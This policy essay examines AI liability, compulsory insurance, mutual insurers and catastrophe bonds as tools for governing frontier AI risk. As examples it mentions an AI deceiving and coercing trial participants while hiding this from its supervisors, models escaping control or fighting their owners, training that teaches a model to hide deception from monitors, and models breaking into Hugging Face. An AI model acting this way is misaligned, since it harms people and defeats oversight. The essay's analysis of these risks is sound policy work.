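Strict liability already applies to some activities that stay dangerous however careful people are. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. After most other accidents, the victim has to prove negligence by identifying a reasonable precaution that the defendant failed to take. In Filan's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil explains how narrow that test is. When a car hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was necessary or the driver needed such a heavy car. Similarly, a court might fault a developer for skipping a precaution its rivals take, but would probably not ask whether the developer should have built the model at all. If nobody knows how to make the model safe, the victim can't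 identify a precaution that the developer should have taken.

Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that strict liability could leave potential victims worse off if the added safety is worth less to them than the extra they pay to insure against injury. This is a serious concern for a developer's customers, who would probably pay for its insurance through higher prices, but less so for third parties harmed in a catastrophe, who buy nothing from the developer.

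In the 2024 interview, Weil proposed that a regulator estimate the worst harm a model could do and require the developer to carry that much insurance. The developer could release the model once it found an insurer willing to sell it an affordable policy. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil would also let a developer insure itself if its investors put up enough money, though that would remove the insurer as an outside inspector.

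Under the yearly policies Weil now prefers, the insurer would reassess the risk after a new frontier training run, a decision to let the public download a model, or the discovery that a model has abilities beyond those the insurer had evaluated. The existing policy would cover ordinary updates. Weil compares this to insurance for workplace injuries, where the insurer bases the premium on estimated payroll for the year and corrects it when the year ends.

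### Insurers instead of hired auditors

The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain a licensed "independent verification organisation" to assess whether they control catastrophic risk adequately, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Weil suggests amending the bill to connect this verification to compulsory insurance. The insurer would do the checking itself or hire specialists who answered to it rather than to the developer.

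Weil objects that under the bill, a developer would choose and pay its own verifier, and could look for a lenient one. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks and other issuers shopped for the agency that would give their securities the best grade. The bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), has some safeguards for a separate yearly audit. It forbids financial ties between developer and auditor, and payment that depends on the result. But an auditor can still expect to lose next year's contract if its report is harsh.

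Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed verifiers, argues that competition between them will improve their methods faster than any fixed set of rules could. Weil agrees that competition helps but thinks it produces accuracy only when mistakes are expensive for those who make them. An insurer loses money on claims if it sets its price too low and loses the client if it sets it too high. Weil's best historical example is Underwriters Laboratories, which American fire insurers backed in 1894 because they needed honest tests of electrical equipment. Manufacturers now pay for the tests. Weil thinks this still works because the people who buy an appliance are usually the ones it might harm, whereas the victims of a rogue AI model may never have bought anything from its developer.

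Fires are frequent, however, so a fire insurer soon finds out if its tests are poor. An AI insurer might go decades without a catastrophic claim, and in that time a careless insurer would look more profitable than a careful one and could take the careful one's clients by charging less. Cyber insurers also had their own money at risk, yet they kept using short questionnaires because clients disliked longer ones. Weil accepts that having money at risk is not enough, and wants insurers to hold adequate capital and developers to keep paying part of each loss. An insurer still has more reason than an auditor to look closely, but this advantage is greatest for frequent, moderate losses, which would matter least to a catastrophe mandate.

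### Extra damages after a near miss

Courts can already award punitive damages on top of compensation for the victim's loss. The economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued that these should make up for the cases in which a wrongdoer escapes liability. If a company is held liable for only one in four of the harms it causes, it should pay four times the damage in that case. Weil applies this reasoning to disasters that would bankrupt any defendant or leave no working courts.

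In Weil's example, an AI system has to run a clinical trial of a risky drug and cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces 100 people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. Each participant suffers $100,000 of harm, so ordinary compensation totals $10 million. The jury also finds that releasing the system created a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of damage on average. The expected harm is $2 billion. Divided among the 100 participants, this would give each another $20 million, 200 times their ordinary compensation.

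The $2 billion award equals the risk the developer took, but it would fully deter the developer only if a near miss like this one was certain to happen. A developer that saw a 1 per cent chance of such a failure would expect to pay only $20 million in extra damages. The award would have to be $200 billion for the developer to take the full $2 billion into account.

These sums grow quickly. Suppose another project has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $100 million harm, which the developer can pay for, and a 0.01 per cent chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, which nobody can pay for. The catastrophe has an expected cost of $1 billion. Since the developer will only pay after the smaller harm, the extra damages for that harm have to be $1 billion ÷ 0.01, or $100 billion.

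Weil's general formula gives the same answer. In simplified notation,

extra damages = *N* × (*C* / *T*) × *e*,

where *N* is the expected cost of the uninsurable harm, *C* is the plaintiff's ordinary compensation and *T* is all the ordinary compensation that the developer should have expected to pay when it took the risk. The last term, *e*, measures how far precautions against this particular injury would also reduce the chance of catastrophe, compared with precautions against the developer's other payable harms. In the example, *N* is $1 billion, *C* is $100 million, *T* is 1 per cent of $100 million, or $1 million, and *e* is 1. If the injury came from a faulty billing system that had nothing to do with the catastrophe, *e* would be zero and the victim would get no extra damages.

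A jury would have to estimate *N* and *e* from the evidence of rival experts. It would judge the risk by what the developer knew or should have known beforehand, since the catastrophe has not happened by the time of the trial. Weil argues in the interview that juries need not be accurate, provided that their estimates are not consistently too high or too low. Developers change their behaviour in response to the award they expect, and if the rule works well, few will ever have to pay one.

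### Hanson's checklist

The economist Robin Hanson had already proposed a simpler version, in the blog post *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario in which an AI system rapidly improves itself, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson reasoned that for every such disaster there would be many near misses, so penalties that rose with the closeness of the miss would also discourage the worst case. Like Weil, Hanson combined strict liability with compulsory insurance. The damages would be

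*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*ⁿ,

where *H* is the harm to the victims, *M* and *F* are numbers that lawmakers choose, and *n* is how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm. The signs include self-improvement, deliberate deception, theft and a fight with the owners for control.

Suppose *M* is $10 million and *F* is 3. An accident that did $10 million of harm would cost the developer $180 million if two of the signs contributed, and about $14.6 billion if six did. Because of *M*, even an accident that did almost no damage would cost about $7.3 billion if six signs contributed. This is an advantage over Weil's formula, which gives a tiny award for a tiny injury unless the expected total is just as small.

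Weil considers Hanson's formula arbitrary because it gives every sign equal weight and treats some matters of degree as yes-or-no questions. It also leaves out how likely the catastrophe was. But the formula would let an insurer work out in advance what a given kind of accident would cost, which would be very hard if the award depended on a jury's view of a 1-in-10,000 risk. Weil would accept a simpler formula in legislation if someone found one that tracked the danger well enough.

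A reply to Hanson, also called *Foom Liability*, proposed requiring the most ambitious AI companies to insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. Its author had at first thought Hanson's idea amounted to a near-total ban.

### Who could pay $100 billion?

The extra damages depend on how often a near miss comes before the catastrophe. The table keeps the expected cost of the catastrophe at $1 billion and changes only the chance of a near miss.

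| Chance of a near miss | Extra damages needed | Who could pay |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | $2 billion | An insurer, if it sold the policy Trout suggests |
| 5 per cent | $20 billion | Insurers together, at about the limit of what they could supply |
| 1 per cent | $100 billion | Anthropic, from the $131 billion it reported having on hand |
| 0.1 per cent | $1 trillion | Probably no company |

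Weil's scheme therefore works best for dangers that give plenty of warning. If the smaller harm had a 1 per cent chance of occurring, a developer worth $10 billion would go bankrupt and pay only a tenth of the award. This is still a great improvement, because the extra damages would raise its owners' expected loss from about $2 million to about $101 million across the two risks. But the catastrophe alone has an expected cost of $1 billion, so the developer would still bear only about a tenth of the expected cost it creates.

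Insurance could fill little of that gap. Weil said in 2024 that policies tended to top out at around $10 billion, although the paper had treated harms of up to $1 trillion as insurable. Weil would start with a low threshold and raise it for any developer that proved it could buy more cover. A developer with a $100 billion policy, for example, would pay ordinary compensation for harms up to that amount, and only the risk of larger harms would count towards extra damages. If an insurer agreed to cover the $100 billion award, set aside the full sum and paid its investors 8 per cent a year, the premium would be $9 billion, of which only $1 billion would pay for the expected loss.

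The limit on what a company can pay also undermines Weil's argument that jury errors cancel out. Suppose the right award is $100 billion, but half of all juries award $10 billion and the other half $190 billion. The average award is correct, but a company with $131 billion cannot pay the higher award in full. It would pay either $10 billion or $131 billion, which averages $70.5 billion.

An award this size could also hurt other creditors. When the drug maker Purdue Pharma went bankrupt, it faced at least $40 trillion of potential claims over the painkiller OxyContin, according to *Tort Law in a World of Scarce Compensatory Resources*. In an American bankruptcy, lenders with collateral are paid before accident victims. If a few plaintiffs held a $100 billion award, they would take most of what remained, and people the developer had injured in unrelated ways would receive very little.

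Human extinction makes the sums far larger. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so the deaths of 8 billion people would count as a loss of $80 quadrillion, even ignoring everyone who would have lived later. A one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction therefore has an expected cost of $80 billion. If the chance of a near miss were 1 per cent, the extra damages would have to be $8 trillion to cover that cost.

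Present law could produce the opposite result. In almost every American state, relatives can sue over a death for what they themselves lost, but nobody can sue for the value of the life to the person who died. Weil points out that if courts applied this rule literally, a quick and painless extinction would lead to zero damages, because nobody would survive to suffer a loss. Weil doubts that a court would go that far, but wants legislatures to include the value of the lost life in damages.

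### What the Constitution and state law allow

American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. A developer that took every known precaution would not owe them, even if it knew that some danger remained. Weil thinks courts are unlikely to drop this requirement. State legislatures could drop it, but when they change the law on accidents, they nearly always make it harder to sue.

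The Supreme Court also limits the size of awards under the constitutional guarantee of due process. In 2003 it rejected a punitive award of $145 million in a case with $1 million of compensation. Calandrillo (2012) describes the resulting rule as a presumption that the ratio of punitive damages to compensation should be in single digits. The $100 billion award has a ratio of 1,000 to 1. At 9 to 1, a court could add at most $900 million to $100 million of compensation. A 1 per cent chance of paying that amount has an expected cost to the developer of $9 million, less than a hundredth of the risk.

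The ratio is not absolute. In 1993 the Court upheld a $10 million award to a company that had lost only $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more damage. Weil notes that some precedents support high multiples. But in a 2007 case against the tobacco company Philip Morris, the Court ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit, and that only potential harm to the plaintiff counts. In a lawsuit over an AI near miss, nearly all the people a catastrophe would have harmed would not be plaintiffs.

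Weil hopes a statute would satisfy the Court by warning developers in advance. That would answer the complaint that a company could not have foreseen the penalty, but it may not satisfy the rule about outsiders. A legislature might do better to make the developer pay the state instead of the plaintiffs, although the Constitution also forbids excessive fines. The original paper suggested sending part of the money to a fund for AI safety, and Hanson later wrote that most of it should go to a much wider group than the victims.

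Some states also forbid companies to insure against punitive damages, and many policies exclude them, so a developer might have full cover for the $100 million of compensation and none for the $100 billion of punitive damages. The insurer would then have no more reason to worry about a near miss than about any other $100 million claim. A federal mandate could override the state bans. The usual argument for the bans is that wrongdoers should bear their own punishment, but this is less persuasive when the damages are a charge for taking a risk. Even without the bans, no insurer is likely to cover such damages in full.

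### What the premium leaves out

Weil concedes that a very large, very unlikely disaster would barely affect the premium, because an insurer that could not pay for it has no more at stake than a paid auditor. If a developer with a $2 billion policy has a 0.01 per cent chance of causing the $10 trillion catastrophe, that risk adds only $200,000 to the insurer's expected yearly payout. The expected harm is $1 billion, 5,000 times as much. A developer that doubled that chance would therefore pay only about $200,000 more in premiums.

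Besides shared liability among developers and a government backstop, Weil suggests requiring insurers to disclose their risk assessments and holding them liable for false ones. Disclosure could reveal dangers that an insurer found while examining a developer closely but that did not affect the premium. It would also show regulators when two insurers had assessed the same developer very differently.

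Liability for false assessments would be harder to enforce. As with Trout's survey of experts, years without a catastrophe would not show whose estimate was right, and after a catastrophe the insurer might have no money left to pay a penalty. The rule could still be enforced against an insurer that hid a worrying test result or told the regulator something different from what its own engineers believed, if someone checked the records before a disaster. An insurer might respond by asking its engineers fewer questions, so the law would also have to specify what an assessment must examine.

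Weil would keep public oversight for the dangers that the premium does not reflect. This is the most reliable of the remedies, but it weakens one of Weil's main arguments. In the 2026 essay, Weil claims that the government could supervise insurers without expertise in AI, because it would only have to set the required cover and check that insurers were solvent and followed the rules. But to oversee catastrophic risks, the government would need experts who could challenge a developer's technical judgment. Weil says that if it could reliably build a public body with that expertise, there would be much less reason to leave verification to private companies. Insurers would still help that body by giving it more information and taking over routine inspections.

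### When the same precautions do not help

Weil answers much of this by arguing that precautions against insurable losses also reduce uninsurable ones. Better protection against theft, stronger containment during tests and closer monitoring of AI agents would prevent both small and large accidents. The July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face supports this claim. The damage was modest, but the incident involved weak safeguards and a failure of containment, which would also play a part in many of the worst scenarios.

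Other dangers have little in common with ordinary claims. Suppose a developer has a 20 per cent chance each year of facing $500 million in claims because its AI agents delete businesses' files or send payments to the wrong accounts. Spending $20 million a year on backups and payment limits would halve that chance and save its insurer an average of $50 million a year. The developer also has a 0.01 per cent chance each year of helping a terrorist create a disease that does $10 trillion of damage. Spending another $20 million a year on better screening of dangerous biology requests would halve that chance and reduce expected harm by $500 million a year. But if the policy pays out at most $2 billion, the screening would save the insurer an average of only $100,000 a year. An accurate premium would therefore give the developer almost no reason to pay for the screening, even though it would strongly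 encourage the backups and payment limits.

Some measures might even reduce small losses while making a catastrophe more likely. For example, a developer could train a model until the developer's monitors no longer caught it deceiving customers. Both risks would fall if the training made the model honest. But the training might instead teach the model to hide its deception better. Claims would then fall, and the insurer might lower the premium even though the model had become more dangerous.

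Weil's damages formula is meant to stop developers from saving money by preventing near misses without making a catastrophe less likely, but it works only if they can pay the damages. If the developer in the earlier example halved the chance of a near miss to 0.5 per cent without making the catastrophe less likely, the extra damages would double to $200 billion and its expected bill for them would remain $1 billion. But a developer worth $10 billion could not pay more than $10 billion in either case, so its expected bill would fall from $100 million to $50 million. Even a company that could pay in full would escape the extra damages if it eliminated near misses altogether. In an online discussion, Weil agreed that liability could push companies to eliminate near misses without doing much about the catastrophe.

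Some disasters may happen without an earlier near miss to punish. A terrorist might succeed at the first attempt, or a capable model might behave well until it could do serious damage. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, accepts that punishing near misses would not work if they were unlikely, and lists other gaps. Developers might move to countries with weaker rules, and a court judgment is hard to enforce against a foreign company with few local assets. Governments can often refuse to let people sue them, and officials respond more to politics than to damages, so liability would do little if a government took over the leading developers.

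## Trout's proposal: a large mandate for few developers, met by a mutual insurer

Trout would write the mandate so that all the leading developers end up with the same specialised insurer. Weil would instead let insurers compete for each developer, so a developer that disliked one insurer's questions could look for another. In December 2025 Trout compared the single-insurer plan with a weaker mandate that would be much easier for developers to satisfy.

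| | Weak mandate | Strong mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many AI developers and businesses that use AI | A few developers at the frontier |
| Harms covered | A wide range, including many small and frequent ones | Named catastrophes |
| Required limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Allowed | None for critical infrastructure, weapons of mass destruction or failures spread by AI agents |
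| Who may provide the cover | Any insurer, including a developer's own captive | Only insurers with a high rating for financial strength, and no captive that insures only its parent |

Trout expects insurers to sell the small policies readily. Several would compete to enter a new market and gather data on its claims, which would hold prices down. If the law accepted insurers with weak finances, some might charge too little to cover their losses. Most would wait for claims before studying the risk closely, and they would exclude catastrophes wherever the law let them. Businesses would gain some clarity, because insurers would probably remove AI from ordinary policies and cover it separately.

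Forbidding the exclusions would help only a little if the policies stayed small, because small premiums would pay for little inspection. An industry insider told Trout that insurers might at best set up a working group on AI catastrophes, and at worst give the job to someone with an "already crowded desk". By a rough calculation, a $100 million policy would bring in $3 million a year at 3 per cent of the limit, the top of the usual range for technology companies' professional errors cover. An insurer that spent a tenth of that on inspection would have $300,000 for each client, compared with $17 million from the $170 million premium worked out earlier for a $2 billion policy.

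### What insurers said they would sell

Ordinary insurers would probably sell the small policy but not the large one. Annual premiums of 6 to 10 per cent of the policy limit came up in Trout's conversations with insurers, so a $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. Trout expects only a few insurers that specialise in unusual risks to offer a policy that large, and expects cover to be unavailable much above $500 million.

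These conversations were not offers, and many insurers have since moved to exclude AI from their policies. But OpenAI has reportedly bought $300 million of cover, so a policy of that size seems possible. Trout bases the much higher ceiling of $20 billion on companies whose risks insurers already understand.

A legislature that demanded $2 billion in coverage immediately could therefore halt frontier development. It could avoid this by starting at about $300 million and raising the amount once a new, larger insurer was ready. The early policies would pay for less inspection, but victims would have some protection while the new insurer raised its capital.

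### Keeping captives out

Trout expects that the richest companies would use captives if the law accepted them. Smaller developers would then face very high premiums or find no cover at all. Naik (2026), in *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel 'Explosive' Growth*, reports that captives are already spreading fast as a way to insure the physical risks of data centres.

A captive saves its parent an outside insurer's mark-up. It also lets the parent reveal less about itself, which defeats the purpose of an inspection. Financial ratings put little pressure on a captive. An ordinary insurer with a poor rating loses customers, but a captive's only customer is its parent, which may have wanted the extra risk. A thinly funded captive would also repeat the weakness of coal self-bonding, since it would depend on its parent's finances.

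A simple ban would be easy to evade. In a common arrangement called fronting, an independent insurer issues the policy and passes nearly all the risk to the client's captive through reinsurance. Two developers could also set up a captive together, so that it insured more than one parent. The law would have to be based on who finally bears the loss, and require the insurer to keep a minimum share of the risk or pass that share to companies that no developer controls.

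### A mutual or a compulsory pool

Trout proposes that the government encourage developers to form a mutual, and threaten to create a compulsory pool if they do not. In a mutual, the developers would put up the capital and pay premiums, and would get back any money left over. In a compulsory pool, known as a joint underwriting association, insurers share a risk that the ordinary market will not cover. If American property and casualty insurers had to share $10 billion of cover for five developers in proportion to their surplus, an insurer with $10 billion of surplus would take on about $91 million, which it could survive losing. But if the developers' premiums were too low, the insurer's other customers might have to make up the difference.

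Trout expects a pool to charge more than a mutual and probably to invest less in preventing accidents. Trout cites American Nuclear Insurers as the precedent, but insurers formed that pool before Congress made nuclear cover compulsory. Forcing unwilling insurers to cover AI might be harder.

The threat of a pool or a mandate has to be credible, because a mutual is expensive for its members and without that threat they could choose to pay nothing. Suppose a compulsory pool charged 10 per cent of the limit, or $200 million a year for $2 billion of cover. A mutual might have five members, each with an independent 1 per cent chance a year of a total loss. By the earlier calculation it would need $4 billion of capital, or $800 million from each member. If a member could otherwise earn 8 per cent on that money, contributing it would cost $64 million a year. With $20 million for expected losses,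 the total would be $84 million, less than half the pool's price. But if the member could earn 20 per cent by buying more chips, the total would be $180 million and most of the saving would disappear.

### Why companies that could pay would still take too little care

Trout thinks developers' inability to pay damages is a smaller problem than several others, which would remain even if every developer could pay in full. One is that a developer's safety research also benefits its competitors. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, compares this to fire protection in eighteenth-century Philadelphia, where wooden houses stood close together. An owner who built in brick also protected the neighbours, who paid nothing. An insurer that covered the whole street would gain from every house the brick saved. In 1752 Benjamin Franklin founded a mutual insurer there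 that encouraged brick construction and helped improve firefighting equipment.

Suppose each of five developers has a 1 per cent chance a year of causing a $2 billion disaster, and has the money to pay for it. A $10 million research project would lower each developer's chance to 0.8 per cent. Each would save $4 million in expected damages, so none would fund the project alone. A captive insurer would make the same calculation as the developer that owns it, as would five competing insurers with one client each. A single insurer covering all five would save $20 million, so it would pay for the research. The developers could also agree to split the bill, but each would be better off if the others paid.

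Overconfidence is another problem. If a founder thinks the chance of disaster is 0.1 per cent when it is really 1 per cent, a $5 million precaution that halves the risk seems to cut expected losses by only $1 million, when it actually cuts them by $10 million. An insurer with a better estimate could offer a discount of that size or make the precaution a condition of cover. A compulsory pool might do this better than a mutual, because a mutual would rely on the developers' own engineers, whose optimism could bias its estimates.

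The race for market share is harder to correct with a premium. Suppose releasing a model a week early earns a developer $50 million, but $45 million of that comes from customers who would otherwise have bought from a rival. The release creates only $5 million of new value and adds $10 million of expected harm, so society loses $5 million overall. Even a perfectly accurate premium, which would charge the developer the full $10 million, would leave it $40 million ahead and would not make it wait.

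Trout argues that higher premiums would slow the race, but in this example they would have to rise by more than the expected harm to do so. A rule would work better, because if one insurer required every developer to finish the same tests before release, none would fall behind the others by waiting.

There is some evidence that a single insurer does more to prevent losses. Trout cites research on Swiss housing insurance, in which insurers with a monopoly invested more in prevention than competing ones. But house fires, unlike AI catastrophes, are common enough for an insurer to learn which investments work.

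### The mutual proposed in September 2026

In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (September 2026), Trout, Kvist and Dattani propose a mutual insurer that would enforce safety standards, organise peer reviews of incidents and pool safety research. They argue that existing liability law is inadequate because courts are slow and most cases end in settlements that lawyers draft, without an expert investigation of what went wrong.

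Kvist and Dattani founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where they and Trout work. The company sells cover for AI risks and develops standards, audits and risk models for insurers. It could gain business from a mutual, which would need all three.

The incident reviews would fill a gap. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, California officials said the incident did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but European rules do not require an independent investigation. The voluntary investigations that followed produced useful lessons but left important questions open. A mutual could require its members to cooperate with reviews as a condition of cover, even when the damage was too small for a claim.

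The three largest American developers were already planning something similar without the insurance. A week before the mutual proposal appeared, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). They would model it on FINRA, the American securities industry's self-regulatory body. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. Its planned tasks include supporting outside tests before release, setting rules for reporting incidents and accrediting auditors, according to Li's Chinese-language *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic Push to Set Up an AI Safety Organisation* (2026).

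A mutual's main advantage over a standards body is that it would have to pay if its standards failed. It could also support a standards body by refusing to cover developers that did not meet the body's rules, and its claims would show where those rules were too weak.

### Capital from a handful of members

The leading developers can afford a $2 billion mandate with or without a mutual. An $800 million contribution would be about 0.6 per cent of the $131 billion that Anthropic reported having on hand. Pooling the money makes sense because five developers are unlikely to need all of it in the same year.

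| How five developers could each meet a $2 billion requirement | Money set aside | Available if all five caused disasters at once | Who loses money when one is careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate trust funds or fully funded captives | $10 billion from the developers | $10 billion | That developer |
| A mutual | $4 billion from the developers | $4 billion, unless members paid in more | All five developers |
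| A compulsory pool | $4 billion from insurers | $10 billion, if the insurers could use their other capital | The insurers |

The mutual frees $6 billion that would otherwise be held in trust funds, but it relies on the developers' risks being independent. If one attack worked against all five developers' models, victims could receive only 40% of what they were owed. The mutual could require members to pay more after a disaster, as the nuclear owners' mutual can, but all five would then have claims of their own.

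Even a single disaster would strain the fund. After a $2 billion claim, the members would have to put in $400 million each to refill it, or $500 million each if the responsible developer had gone bankrupt. They would probably also want to raise the capital target, since the disaster would suggest they had underestimated the risk.

Mutuals in other industries can offer more cover because they have many more members and buy reinsurance. Afroze (2026) takes shipowners' mutuals as the model for AI in *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*. Twelve of these mutuals cover more than 90 per cent of the world's ocean-going tonnage. They share any claim above about $10 million and jointly buy reinsurance that raises cover to $3.1 billion for one claim.

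Afroze would create separate AI mutuals for finance, health care and hiring, and require both developers and the larger businesses that use AI to join. Each mutual would pay claims up to $50 million, the mutuals would share losses between $50 million and $500 million, and reinsurers would cover the rest. Wider membership would bring in more money and spread ordinary losses better. It would help less with a catastrophe, because many members would depend on the same few models, and reinsurers would still have to accept the part of the risk they least want.

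### Rivals as inspectors

Members of a mutual have a reason to watch each other because they share losses, but the sums are small for a frontier developer. If one member's carelessness raised its annual chance of a $2 billion loss by half a percentage point, the expected cost would be $10 million a year, or $2 million for each of the five members. A company with billions in revenue would be unlikely to confront a competitor over that amount. The fear that a rival's accident would turn the public against the whole industry would probably matter more, as it did for nuclear companies after Three Mile Island.

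Trout suggests that developers lend engineers to the mutual, as nuclear companies did in a similar programme. But an engineer who investigated a rival's escaped model could learn how the rival trains its systems, which would be far more valuable to an AI company than most of what power plants could learn from each other. Competitors can still share an insurer. Many of the largest American law firms formed mutuals even though they could buy insurance elsewhere, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2025). Afroze's design would reduce the risk of exposing secrets to rivals by letting elected members set the general rules while professional managers assessed risks and handled claims.

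Trout also argues that a mutual would be independent enough because no single member could control its board. That protects against one dominant company but not against a group. If five members had equal votes, three could write standards that suited their own methods and burdened the other two. All five could also review each other leniently, since each would expect to be reviewed eventually. Directors from outside the industry would help with both problems.

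### Antitrust law and the power to refuse cover

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, but the McCarran-Ferguson Act exempts much of the insurance business. Trout argued in January 2026 that the exemption would protect a mutual, and that the government could encourage developers simply by signalling that it would not challenge the plan. The exemption does not cover boycotts, so the mutual could not arbitrarily exclude a developer.

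This limit matters because a developer that could not get mandatory cover would have to stop work. The members could keep out a newcomer without an open boycott by requiring, for example, a security system that cost $100 million a year. According to Li, some people in the industry already worry that the planned standards body could become a barrier to competitors, especially developers of open models. A mandate would make the barrier much higher. A rejected developer would need a quick appeal to someone independent, and the compulsory pool could serve as an insurer of last resort.

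The exemption may also be too narrow to cover the mutual's most important work. Setting premiums is clearly insurance business, but a rule that every member must wait for test results before releasing a model is closer to an agreement between rivals to delay their products, and a court might treat it as one. Afroze proposes legislation that would give mutuals immunity for their work on prices and safety standards. That would remove the uncertainty but also a protection against abuse, so a regulator would need to approve the rules instead.

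### Cheaper ways to reduce claims

A mutual insurer has an incentive to charge too little, because its clients own it. Weil objects to auditors because developers choose and pay them, and a mutual's members would have even more control, since they would elect its board. Trout's safeguard is to require a high financial-strength rating, which would stop the mutual from operating with almost no capital. But the rating agency would have to judge how much capital was enough, and it would have the same trouble as everyone else in estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe.

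The mutual could also reduce claims without reducing harm. Under ordinary negligence law, courts tend to compare a company's precautions with the usual practice in its industry. If the mutual's researchers found a better safeguard and it became standard practice, any member without it could lose in court. A single insurer for the whole industry might therefore prefer to keep standards low. Trout gives this danger as a reason to make developers strictly liable.

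Strict liability would not remove the incentive to lobby for weaker laws. If the mutual persuaded a legislature to halve the cap on developers' liability, it could save as much as it would through years of safety work. Trout replies that lawyers for injured people lobby on the other side, and that courts tend to award more when a defendant is insured. A study of the major American liability reforms of the 1970s and 1980s also found that insurers had surprisingly little influence. This is only partly reassuring, because those insurers were lobbying for themselves, whereas an AI mutual would represent some of the richest companies in the country. Nobody yet knows who the victims of an AI catastrophe would be, so they can't organise to oppose the mutual's lobbying.

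### The risk of displacing public regulation

Trout accepts that effective private regulation might keep governments from developing their own expertise, but argues that private and public regulation can strengthen each other. Private regulators work harder when they expect the government to step in if they fail, and insurers sometimes test ideas that governments later adopt, as happened with airbags. The nuclear industry's history supports this, since its peer reviewers could go to a federal regulator with the power to act when their warnings were ignored.

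In the January 2026 essay, however, Trout wrote that regulating frontier AI could be "largely outsourced to the market". That is hard to reconcile with using insurance to supplement regulation. Such outsourcing would leave the mutual as the main inspector even for harms far above its $2 billion limit.

Events in 2026 suggest that private bodies can at least delay the creation of public ones. According to Li, the White House considered a joint public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia objected. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further. A mutual insurer could give officials another reason to wait, especially if it hired the few specialists a public agency would need.

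FINRA offers a way to limit this problem. Its members help write the rules, inspect firms and expel offenders, but a public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, reviews the rules and has the final say over important decisions, according to the Cato Institute. A law requiring developers to insure could give a regulator the same powers over the mutual, and access to every inspection report. The regulator would then learn from the mutual's engineers, and could order a developer to fix a danger too large for the premium to reflect.

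## Catastrophe bonds: paying for AI disasters with investors' money

A mutual would get most of its capital from the developers it insures. Catastrophe bonds bring in outside investors, such as hedge funds, which risk losing their money in a disaster in return for high interest. Most of these bonds cover hurricanes, earthquakes and other natural disasters. In late November 2026 the total outstanding was $67.6 billion, according to *Catastrophe Bonds, ILS, Reinsurance, Risk Transfer*, the home page of Artemis, a news service that tracks the market.

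Suppose an insurer wants $500 million of cover against Florida hurricanes for three years. It sets up a separate company, which sells $500 million of bonds and keeps the proceeds in safe assets such as government debt. The insurer, known as the sponsor, pays investors a yearly coupon, which works like an insurance premium. Investors also receive the interest on the safe assets. If no qualifying hurricane strikes, they get their $500 million back after three years. If one does, the company pays some or all of the money to the insurer, and the investors lose it. A clause in the contract, called the trigger, defines which hurricanes qualify.

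An ordinary insurer might fail in the disaster it has promised to pay for. The money behind a catastrophe bond is set aside in advance, and the sponsor's other creditors normally cannot touch it. But each dollar of cover needs a dollar of collateral, whereas an insurer that pools many independent policies can back them with much less. *AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) accepts that bonds lack this efficiency, although it argues that pooling does little for rare and severe AI failures.

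### Reti and Weil's bonds for AI developers

Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose that frontier developers sponsor catastrophe bonds without going through an insurer. Each developer would pay a basic coupon plus a surcharge that depended on its safety practices. Investors would judge those practices by a "Catastrophic Risk Index", which an industry consortium or standards authority could build from independent audits and from the tests that groups such as METR and Apollo Research have developed. Developers would also have to publish information about their risks. Reti runs Exona Lab, a start-up that measures AI risk, and so has a commercial interest in the idea.

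Reti and Weil guess that five developers might each pay about $10 million a year. At a coupon of 10 to 14 per cent, those payments would support roughly $350 million to $500 million of bonds, or $70 million to $100 million per developer. By comparison, OpenAI has reportedly bought $300 million of ordinary insurance. Reti and Weil call their figure a minimum and think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years, partly through mandates.

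The richest developers could afford far more than $10 million a year, so investor demand is probably the tighter limit. Covering five developers for $2 billion each, as Trout suggests, would take $10 billion of bonds, about 15 per cent of the whole market and nearly half of the $22 billion sponsors had issued in 2026 by late November. The largest bond of the second quarter, for the insurer State Farm, raised $1.5 billion.

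The bonds' small initial size would also weaken the reward for safety. A developer that cut its coupon from 14 to 10 per cent on $100 million of bonds would save $4 million a year, while Reti and Weil put leading developers' spending on safety research and compliance in the hundreds of millions. On $2 billion of bonds, the same discount would save $80 million a year. The one precedent for linking a bond to precautions is a $600 million bond that a North Carolina property insurer sold in February 2025, which encouraged people to reduce their risk before a storm. It was the first of its kind after several failed attempts, according to GARP (2025), an association of risk managers.

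Even with a good index, perhaps nobody would inspect a developer closely, because each investor would own a small part of the bond and could leave the work to others. If developers paid for the audits behind the index, Weil's own objection to hired verifiers would apply. Papyshev and colleagues suggest that a neutral body assign auditors in rotation from an approved list, and that auditors be barred from selling consulting to the developers they audit.

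### What a $500 million bond would cost

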